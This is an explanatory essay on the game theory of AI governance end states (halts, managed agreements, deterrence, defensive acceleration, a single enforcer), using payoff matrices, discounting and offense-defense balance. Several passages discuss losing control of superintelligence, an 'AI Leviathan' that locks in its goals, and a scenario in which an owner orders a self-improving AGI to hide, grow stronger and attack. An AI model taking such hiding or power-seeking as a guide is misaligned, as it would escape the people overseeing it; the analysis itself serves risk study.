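# How to judge whether a world with advanced AI would stay stable without constant restraint

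## What self-enforcing stability means, and five end states to test

Researchers and officials disagree about where advanced AI development should end up. Some want an indefinite halt short of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Others want rival powers to advance together under inspection, or to restrain one another with threats. Others would spread strong AI widely with strong defenses in place, or give one authority the power to keep everyone else in line. Each proposal describes an end state, meaning a lasting distribution of AI capability, including who holds what and under which rules. Whether an end state would actually last is a separate question from whether people would like it.

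Some arrangements last because nobody able to break them would gain by it. Others last only through forbearance, which means choosing not to take a step that one could take and would gain from. American drivers keep to the right even with no police in sight, because driving on the left would risk a head-on crash. But a driver stuck in a jam beside an empty bus lane would get home sooner by using it. If there is no camera and he stays in the queue anyway, he is forbearing, and the lane stays clear only if nearly everyone behind him does the same every evening.

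Philosophers call driving on one side of the road a convention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as a stock example. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes David Lewis's basic game from 1969, in which two players each choose A or B and get 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't (the points are invented for illustration). Likewise, once two drivers both keep right, either would lose by switching alone, so neither needs a law or a conscience to keep right.

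### Equilibrium and the four payoffs

An outcome is an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, when no player would have gained by changing only their own move, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* defines it. Suppose two powers have agreed not to build AI beyond some level. Each can hold back or advance, so either of them faces four possible results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
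|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | C: mutual restraint | S: waiting while the rival advances |
| **You advance** | T: unanswered breakout | R: race |

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance that breaks an agreement to gain a lead. R here stands for the race, whereas textbooks use R for the reward of mutual restraint and P for the punishment when both defect.

In a single round, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if C is larger than T, and a race is an equilibrium if R is larger than S.

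| | R larger than S | S larger than R |
|---|---|---|
| **C larger than T** | Two equilibria: both hold back, or both race | Both hold back, whatever the other does |
| **T larger than C** | Both race | One advances and the other gives way |

The lower left cell is the prisoner's dilemma if both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses the customary made-up payoffs of 5 for T, 3 for C, 1 for R and 0 for S. With these payoffs, both sides advance and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. In the upper left cell, neither side wants to cheat, but either may advance out of fear that the other will. The security dilemma adds to that fear when one side's steps to protect itself make others less safe.

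Which cell describes AI depends partly on what people believe about the technology. In an essay on the goals of AI governance, the research group Convergence Analysis points out that if builders are likely to lose control of a superintelligent system, building one may be in nobody's interest, even though it could bring a decisive advantage. That belief lowers T below C. But rivals have to share it, because a government that thinks its own engineers can keep control is in a different cell from a rival that does not.

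Real powers also meet more than once, and repetition can rescue restraint even when T is larger than C. The economist Lester Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gave the condition: a party stops cooperating if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. To put this in the four letters, let a party count next year's payoff at a fraction w of this year's, and let one breakout end the agreement for good. Keeping the agreement is worth C + wC + w²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − w). Breaking it brings T once and R every year after, or T + wR/(1 − w). Keeping it is at least as good when

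w ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the invented payoffs above, the threshold is one half, so a party will keep its word if it gives next year more than half the weight it gives this year.

Now suppose the breakout is decisive, so that the winner collects T every year instead of once. Breaking the agreement is then worth T/(1 − w), which exceeds C/(1 − w) at every value of w, so patience no longer helps. In a later chapter of the same title, Telser (1987) assumed that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement after discovering the violation. Ending the agreement does not punish a rival who has already won. Stability therefore depends heavily on the response window, the time others have to respond to a breakout before it becomes decisive.

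So restraint may serve a party's own interest, somebody may enforce it, or it may go against that party's interest. Keeping to the right side of the road serves a driver's own interest. A camera over the bus lane enforces restraint, because it cuts the value of cheating by the fine multiplied by the chance of getting one. In the invented example, cheating for one round gains 2 points, so if the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 points to deter it. If the camera is off, drivers who still stay out of the bus lane are acting against their own interest, which is forbearance.

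An arrangement is self-enforcing when the parties themselves punish any breach and do better by punishing it than by letting it pass, so that each party able to break the arrangement does worse by breaking it. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), who credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with the idea that equilibria are self-enforcing agreements, modelled employment this way. In their model, a firm and a worker keep promises that no contract contains, as long as the job is worth enough more to the two of them together than what they could get apart. An outside authority can also punish breaches, but whoever holds that power needs a reason not to abuse it or stop using it.

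### What a small yearly risk adds up to

People sometimes keep burdensome promises for decades, but they have to renew them under every new leader and in every crisis, and a small yearly chance of failure adds up. The table compares two arrangements using figures invented for illustration.

| Years elapsed | Still standing, at a constant risk of 1% a year | Still standing, if the risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year |
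|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 50 | 61% | 83% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 82% |
| Forever | 0% | 82% |

The middle column is 0.99 raised to the number of years. In the right-hand column the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% each year, to 0.95%, then 0.9025%, and so on. These risks add up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, so the chance of surviving all of them is close to e^−0.2, or about 82%. After ten years the two arrangements are almost impossible to tell apart, so a decade of good behavior is weak evidence about which column a real arrangement belongs in.

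Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the general rule for catastrophes that end civilization. The chance of surviving forever is e raised to minus the total risk over all time, so permanent survival is possible only if that total is finite. A falling risk may not be enough. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, it would shrink toward zero, but its sum would grow without limit. The sum would grow very slowly, though, and with these invented numbers about 87% of such worlds would survive a million years.

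The philosopher Toby Ord works through a similar example in *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*. If existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%. (These figures too are illustrative.) Ord calls the safe condition existential security, and asks for a strict risk budget covering the whole future. *What is existential security* makes a sensible exception for a constant risk that is tiny, if the future is finite. For example, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

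Convergence Analysis sets a bar of several hundred or several thousand years for the expected time to failure, which is more usable than permanence because nobody drafting a treaty can promise that. An arrangement with a constant 1% risk of failure each year would last a century on average, which is too short. At 0.1%, the average would be a thousand years. This strict test applies to irreversible failures. Governments can recover from a lapsed halt if they restore it a year later and no harm was done, but there may be no second attempt if somebody builds an uncontrollable superintelligence during the lapse.

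Self-enforcement alone does not make the total finite, because equilibria can still fail through accident, misjudgment, or an invention that changes the payoffs. It does remove one steady source of risk, which is that parties who would gain by breaking the arrangement may eventually do so. If five governments each had a one-in-500 chance per year of breaking it (an invented figure), they would produce the whole 1%.

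### The time of perils

Many people who worry about catastrophe expect the danger to recede. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* summarizes their view, the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the dangerous period. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but he sees reasons for hope. He argues that institutions and knowledge built once can lower the risk in many later centuries, and that new man-made dangers may stop appearing if technology reaches a ceiling.

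The philosopher David Thorstad finds the case thin. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad observes that people who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning should predict more danger. Ord's appeal to growing wisdom, for example through unity among nations, does not persuade Thorstad either. If a country with 5% of the world's people merged with all the others into one actor, the population it cares about would grow twentyfold. For either of the two largest countries, which hold over 15% each, it would grow less than sevenfold. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs an effect orders of magnitude larger. The perilous period must also be short. At a risk of 20% per century, which Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument, the chance of getting through two centuries is 64%. For ten centuries it is about 11%, and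 for fifty about 1 in 70,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk can fall because safety is a luxury. In their model, a society with technology level A consumes a share x of what it could and gives up the rest for safety, so its consumption is A times x. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α x^β, where β > α > 0. If x stays fixed, better technology raises the risk. But if the society holds its consumption constant and puts all further growth into safety, x shrinks in proportion to 1/A and the risk becomes proportional to A^(α−β), which falls as A rises. If technology grows by 2% a year and β exceeds α by 2.5 (both invented values), the risk falls by about 5% a year, the rate in the right-hand column of the table. The best policy need not hold consumption exactly constant, but it moves in the same direction, because as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them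 and survival matters more. The risk can then rise and later fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar rise and fall that some economists have found in pollution as countries get rich.

One of Thorstad's objections to an earlier model of Aschenbrenner's, in which consumption drove the risk, was that rogue AI and engineered pathogens come from technology and have little to do with consumption. The 2024 model lets technology raise the risk directly, and its authors seem right to believe that it survives this criticism. A different objection still stands. The curve describes what a single planner would choose, whereas safety is a global public good that every nation would rather leave to the others. Carl Shulman, quoted by a commenter in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, likewise objected that the earlier model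 treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision for the whole world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also names lack of coordination as something that could keep the curve from bending down, and adds the danger that AI systems' values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth raises the risk.

The assumption of a single planner matters most for judging an end state. A planner who sets x below 1 is holding back, and a rival who holds back alone may end up with S. The economic argument shows that a rich and united world would buy safety, but it doesn't show whether a divided world could.

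In the same model, halting technological progress is unsafe, because some risk would remain each year at any level of technology and the total over time would be infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. People would face the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were replayed enough times, a catastrophe would presumably occur. In a newer version (2025), they conclude that where any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

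This is a weaker argument against an AI halt than it first appears, because a halt to frontier AI would leave most other technology free to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing dangerous fields while supporting protective ones may do more good than changing the pace of everything. They also give an example in which moving faster makes survival impossible. In it, protective measures make the risk fall in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years, regardless of what happens elsewhere, while dangerous technology multiplies the risk by (1 + t)^k. Total risk over time is finite when k is below 1, so survival is possible, but raising k above 1 makes the total infinite and survival impossible.

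### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If technology keeps producing new means of destruction, waiting for the perils to pass will not work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) states the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what is forbidden, and no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved. Motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.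 He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Reasoning about payoffs helps with only some of the risks Bostrom describes, and an arrangement that is an equilibrium among superpowers can still be destroyed by one person in a laboratory. If a nuclear bomb could have been made from glass, metal and a battery, somebody would have used one out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and no threat would have deterred everyone. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the number of such people might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because a few users of a sufficiently destructive technology are enough to cause a catastrophe. Changing incentives could do more when a first strike is safe, because the danger then comes from a handful of powerful states that each gain by attacking first. Bostrom also considers damage that builds up from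 millions of small acts, as in a much worse version of global warming, and accidents in which even well-coordinated actors go ahead and turn out to be wrong.

Bostrom expects restricting technology or changing people's motives to give only limited protection. He argues that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require far more effective policing within states and far stronger governance between them. He acknowledges that his paper barely discusses the drawbacks of such powers.

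### Five end states

Convergence Analysis defines a "theory of victory" as an endgame, in which the existential risk from AI is negligible for a very long time and humanity keeps its options open, plus a plausible way to get there. Its essay examines three endgames: a moratorium on AI development, an "AI Leviathan" that uses advanced AI to stop anyone else from building it, and defensive acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect more than they help attackers. The essay does not count mutual assured destruction as secure in the nuclear case, because it works only so far as the nuclear powers act rationally. Deterrence among AI powers still deserves a test, if only because the world may drift into it without anyone choosing it. The fifth end state to test is a joint advance under inspection, which the essay does not treat as a separate endgame.

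| End state | Who holds what | What is meant to stop a breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite halt | Nobody has AI above an agreed level | Controls on compute, and penalties for building past the line |
| Managed agreement | Several powers have similar capability, which rises on a shared schedule | Inspection, and the others' ability to catch up or retaliate |
| Mutual deterrence | A few powers have advanced AI and owe one another no common rules | The harm each could do to a rival that attacks or reaches for dominance |
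| Many holders behind strong defenses | States, companies and individuals have advanced AI | Attacks that mostly fail or cost more than they bring in |
| Single enforcer | One state, coalition or AI system is strong enough to stop anyone else from breaking the rules | The enforcer |

Compute here means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI. A managed agreement differs from a halt in that the permitted level rises. A halt sets a fixed limit, and any party that exceeds it is in breach. Under a managed agreement, all parties keep advancing, so inspectors have to distinguish the agreed pace from a slightly faster one. However, a party that cheats gains a lead only over rivals who are also advancing.

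Of the end states, only the single enforcer gives the world something like the planner in the economic models. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI under a single controller could end the time of perils, because it depends on questions about AI that are too difficult to settle in one paper. Convergence Analysis worries about lock-in, because people might never be able to correct a mistake made in building an AI Leviathan. Its rule of thumb is that the Leviathan is not worth building if the first such system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. The rule should instead compare the chance of a bad Leviathan with the chance that the moratorium fails, and allow for which failure would be worse. For illustration, suppose the Leviathan has a 30% chance of going wrong and the moratorium has a 20% chance of succeeding. Under the group's rule, the Leviathan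 would not be worth building, even though it has a 70% chance of working and the moratorium has only a 20% chance.

Actual proposals often combine these end states. Convergence Analysis's AI Leviathan is a halt with an enforcer. Convergence Analysis also suspects that defensive acceleration would work better alongside something like a moratorium than alone, and notes that if defensive acceleration requires countries to slow their offensive AI together, they face the same strategic game as in a halt. A proposal for many holders behind strong defenses may therefore include an unstated agreement among a few of them to hold back.

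## Who could break the arrangement, and what they would gain

Judging an end state starts with a list of everyone who could break it. The list should include actors who would probably never try, since the end state may depend on their restraint.

| End state | Who could break it | What the breaker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite halt | Anyone with enough compute and skill to train past the line | Superintelligence while nobody else has it |
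| Managed agreement | Any party, or a laboratory inside one, that runs ahead of schedule | A lead over rivals who are also advancing |
| Mutual deterrence | Any power that could disarm a rival or reach dominance before the others react | Freedom from the threat that held it back |
| Many holders behind strong defenses | Anyone who could make one large attack succeed | Money, power or, for a few people, the destruction itself |
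| Single enforcer | The enforcer, or whichever faction controls it | Rule over everyone else, perhaps for good |

How many actors could break the arrangement depends on how few resources it takes. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that only well-resourced states could run the first superintelligence project, the United States above all and possibly China. They concede that better algorithms, or training across many sites, might change this. A thief could also close much of the gap cheaply by copying a finished model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most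 cognitive tasks. Starting such a project is much easier than finishing it, but finishing becomes easier as training gets cheaper.

The number of actors matters because one may be enough to break the arrangement. Suppose each actor independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of breaking it over some period. With n actors, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for ten actors, 52% for 72, and 99.996% for a thousand. To keep that chance at 10% with a thousand actors, each actor's own chance would have to be about 1 in 9,500.

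Real actors are not independent. If only a shared shock would push them to break out, and it would push all of them at once, the total risk stays near 1%. But well-meaning actors can also make mistakes separately. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which responsible people disagree about what is safe and the least cautious of them decides the outcome.

### When racing beats restraint

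The next step is to compare each listed actor's payoff from an unanswered breakout (T) with its payoff from mutual restraint (C). In a prisoner's dilemma, T is higher than C. If C is higher, but racing is still the better reply to a racing rival, the two sides face a trust problem, also called a stag hunt.

A post titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) offers a simple way to tell them apart. Score the world in which nobody builds superintelligence as 0, winning with a controlled system as W, and losing control as −D. If the chance of losing control is q, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is more than 0, so that T exceeds C, only when

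q < W/(W + D).

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. These ratios are guesses, and people will disagree about them. One commenter on the post noted that a leader who hopes AI will cure aging may put a very high value on winning quickly.

The post answers the commentator Hunter Ash, whom it quotes as saying that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash worries that a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if the other builds in secret and succeeds. That danger is real, but it concerns S, the payoff of waiting while a rival advances. A low S makes people afraid of being left behind, but it doesn't make them want to break an agreement they expect others to keep.

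In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) get a similar result for two countries that both suffer if either one accelerates. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that holds back while the other accelerates has only a chance x. A country that accelerates while the other holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c from the added shared risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c and a trust problem if c exceeds the gain. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 30% for x, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

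An actor gains less by breaking the arrangement when coming second is nearly as good as coming first. A deal to share the benefits would narrow that gap, and Eric Drexler argues that abundance would too, because it would leave little worth seizing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

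### Four strategic worlds

Rivals are rarely equal, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build the difference into their model. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is now the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1 (winner takes all). Uncontrolled superintelligence costs both of them K. (Roussel and colleagues write C for this cost, a letter already in use here for mutual restraint.)

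The other two variables are the capability gap Δ and the technological uncertainty σ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so for a given lead, a larger σ brings the leader's chance of winning closer to 50%.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, whereas one that pauses has none. They base the 15% on surveys, including one of over 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but no survey measured the risk of racing itself. Racing carries this risk, but the added speed raises a state's chance of beating a pausing opponent from 50% to 82% when the rivals are equal and σ is 0.1.

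Let p be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. Setting the value of pausing equal to the value of racing gives two thresholds. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

K ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))p − 1,

and the best reply to a rival that races when

K ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)p − 1.

These thresholds separate four "worlds". In the world of preemption, the harm from losing control is too small to deter either state, so both race. In the world of trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to, so both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. In safe harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause. The world of subversion arises only when one state is ahead. The leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

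For two equal rivals, the formulas give these boundaries (calculated from assumed inputs):

| Inputs | Both race if K is below | Either outcome is stable if K is | Both pause if K is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, but racing risks 5% | 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | 5.2 |

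A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain because there is less to gain by racing. More uncertainty also helps because cutting corners does less to improve the odds of winning. With σ at 0.2, a government that races while an equal rival pauses wins 68% of the time instead of 82%. If governments thought racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, as in the last row, losing control would have to be nearly three times as bad as a safe win is good before a pause could hold at all.

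The result changes when one side has a clear lead. If the leader in the first row instead has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, both race when K is below about 1.4 and both pause when it is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races. So a lead can make the leader more likely to pause, leaving the laggard as the side more likely to break the arrangement.

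With W at 1, K measures how much worse it is to lose control than to lose to a rival. A government that saw no difference would set K to 0 and race in every row. People have thought this way before. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race, with officials accepting a double-digit risk of losing control rather than falling behind.

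The model is of limited use for judging an indefinite halt, because when both states pause in it, they still compete, only more slowly and safely, until one wins. With W at 1, the loser still loses everything. A lasting halt would leave both sides undefeated, which is worth more to a state that mainly wants security and less to one that wants to win.

### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman consider states that mainly want security. They accept two premises held by people who favor a race: superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these premises imply three dangers for a state that races. Its rivals may go to war to stop it. It may lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than any army. And if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system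 could overthrow the state's constitution. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead while its rivals hold back, so it would have reason to show restraint if it trusted them to do the same.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for C, 2 for T, 1 for R and 0 for S. If a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability h, it does at least as well by holding back itself when

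h ≥ (R − S)/((R − S) + (C − T)).

With these payoffs, confidence of 1/9 in the rival, or about 11%, would be enough. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

In another example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China wouldn't build one. Both sets of numbers are invented, but the gap between the 11% in the first example and the 90% here shows that calling the situation a "trust problem" says little about how much confidence is needed. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the second example leaves out war and domestic tyranny. If those raised the danger of building to 40%, then 60% confidence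 would be enough.

The required confidence also has to cover every rival at once. If each rival has a 1% chance of defecting, the chance that all of them hold back is 90.4% with ten rivals and 89.5% with eleven, so the eleventh brings it below a 90% requirement. Roussel and colleagues model only two players, but they also expect that adding more would shrink the range in which a pause is rational.

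### Repetition, and promises that cannot bind

If a party gets more this year from breaking the arrangement (T) than from keeping it (C), it has a reason to keep it only if breaking it would reduce its later payoffs. When the choice repeats every year, that later loss can be enough to deter a break if w, the weight the party gives next year relative to this one, is at least (T − C)/(T − R), where R is its yearly payoff after the arrangement collapses. With invented payoffs of 5 for T, 3 for C and 1 for R, w must be at least one half.

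Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, adds the chance d that others detect a breach. A breach that may go unnoticed costs the cheat less on average, so the condition becomes

w ≥ (T − C)/((T − C) + d(C − R)).

With the same payoffs, a party that faces a 50% chance of detection must value next year at least 67% as much as this year to keep to the arrangement. If the chance of detection is only 10%, that minimum rises to 91%. Every party has to meet this condition, which assumes no false alarms.

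Patience does not help against a decisive breakout, and Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that ends the game. If everyone knows which round will be the last, nobody has a reason to hold back in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round, so the agreement collapses.

If AGI's arrival time is random, restraint can last while AGI seems far off. In one version of the model, each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives, which happens with probability a in each round. Suppose the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds the loss from added risk by 0.6 (an invented figure). Mutual restraint is then stable only if, in each round before AGI arrives, a country gains at least 0.6 × a/(1 − a) more under restraint than it would by racing alone. That minimum is about 0.07 when a is 10%,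 0.6 when it is 50%, and 5.4 when it is 90%. The model keeps a constant, but the comparison suggests that an agreement could work for years and then fail as AGI came within reach, even if nobody's aims had changed.

A party that expects to fall behind may also attack before it does. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain some wars as commitment problems, in which a rising power would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise later.

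Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance once its rival's AI matures. The winner would keep the whole stake permanently, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of it by fighting. Fighting now is worth 50% − 10%, or 40% of the stake. Later, the rival could get 80% − 10%, or 70%, by force, so it would not leave the weaker state more than 30%. Even if the rival gave up everything for the first year, waiting would be worth (1 − w) + 0.3w, where w is the weight the state gives to all later years. This is less than 0.4 when w is above 6/7. Patience makes an agreement between equals easier to keep, but here it favors war because the state's share shrinks after the first year.

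Katzke and Futerman expect this logic to apply to superintelligence, perhaps through attacks on data centers and chip factories before a project is finished. If so, T should include the chance of a war on the way to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

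### Many holders of self-improving AI

In the one-shot models above, much of the reason for restraint is the chance of losing control. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd asks what happens once engineers have solved that problem. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders. If progress is fairly gradual, nobody will easily perform a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building AGI. Obedient AGIs will therefore spread and soon be able to improve themselves. Sooner or later, an owner will order one to hide, grow stronger and attack. Because the first to attack probably wins, Herd compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players.

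Better alignment makes a breakout more attractive because it makes each system safer. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, cutting the probability of losing control from 20% to 5% gives a side a better expected outcome from breaking out while others hold back than from mutual restraint. This turns a trust problem, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the others, into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking out even if the others hold back.

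One reader of the post objected that if the first attack wins, it is itself a pivotal act, so pivotal acts cannot be so difficult. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult, and that leaders may delay it until it would be bloodier. This seems right, but it narrows the claim, because the danger then lies in a period when attacks are difficult yet still decisive. Another reader doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biology. If they don't, T falls and the argument becomes much weaker.

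Another suggestion is that every owner would have superhuman advisers, who would warn against a ruinous contest. Good advice can solve a trust problem, because the adviser can point to an outcome that everyone prefers and nobody wants to leave. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, an adviser loyal to one owner would recommend attacking. To prevent this, the advisers would need a way to make promises binding, and Herd identifies none that would work.

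After the discussion, Herd concluded that a handful of governments with AGI might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. Herd now thinks the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before it spreads, even at some risk. Herd hopes they will declare a moratorium, enforce it with their own AGI and share the benefits.

### Whose beliefs and whose payoffs

Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face. Suppose again that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that one government puts the risk at 5% while its rival puts it at 20%. By its own estimate, the first is better off building whether or not its rival does. The second would prefer that both hold back, but it knows the first will not, so it races too. Dasdan proves more generally that mutual defection can be the only equilibrium even when just one of the players would betray a cooperator.

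Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters by researchers, polls (in one, 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity), and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is decent evidence about experts and the public, but weaker about the few people who would decide. Rendall and colleagues describe a Trump administration that seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment. They also note that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals may each believe they are ahead.

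Groups within a state can also have interests that differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues concede that a governing party that faces elections every four years may choose what is bad for the country in the long run. The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap* raises a harder problem, because a system that lets a small group dominate its own country is a disaster for the country but may be what the group wants. Companies have their own incentives too. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and they doubt that China is racing.

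"The United States" is too broad an entry for the list of actors, because a president, the head of a leading laboratory and an engineer with access to the model could each break an agreement that serves the country well. Each of them needs a separate estimate of T and C.

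## Whether attack or defense has the advantage

A party that could break an end state has less reason to try if its attack would probably fail. The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed for a successful defense. When defense takes few resources, an unanswered breakout (T) gains less because the victims can still protect themselves, and waiting while a rival advances (S) does less harm. For example, strong defenses might cut T from the textbook 5 to an invented value of 2 and raise S from 0 to an invented 2, while C stayed at 3 and R at 1. Each side would then do better by holding back whatever the other did, so neither would need to trust the other.

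### Jervis's two variables

Political scientists first worked out this idea for armies and navies. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself also threaten others. Two countries that only want to be left alone may therefore arm against each other. The problem is much worse between states than between neighbors. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the people next door, but Britain before World War I needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy strong enough for that could also seize German trade and colonies.

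Jervis argues that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and on whether anyone can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. He splits the question of advantage into two. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

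The relative cost of attack and defense matters most for arms races. Suppose, using invented ratios, that 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of new arms. If one side adds $100 million, the other answers with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, until total new spending levels off at $200 million. If it instead takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, the additions grow from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million and keep growing. The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis, because it gives a government that merely fears war a reason to start one.

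Jervis combined the two variables into four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A milder dilemma: peaceful states can often all be secure enough |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed, though an aggressor's weapons give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

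Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the upper right cell, and Europe before 1914 to the upper left. But the leaders of 1914 had misjudged their weapons. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and he believed that Europe could have been in the doubly stable world if its governments had understood this. An arrangement that would otherwise be stable can fail because people wrongly believe that attack is easy.

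Jervis also explains why a high S is so valuable. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding, rather than having to choose at the same time. It can therefore ignore ambiguous signs of danger that a more fragile state would have to act on.

AI seems to belong in the upper row of the table. A system that finds software flaws for engineers to repair also finds flaws that intruders can use, so a government cannot show that its intentions are peaceful by owning only defensive systems. It is harder to say whether AI belongs on the left or the right of that row.

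### Can anyone measure the balance, and does it decide wars?

In 1998, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the ratio is 3 to 1, and a higher ratio is better for the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio can change as spending grows, so $6 million may not overcome $2 million of defense. Success is also often partial, as when an attack disrupts some of a country's infrastructure. Anyone giving a ratio therefore has to state the level of defensive spending and the degree of success it applies to.

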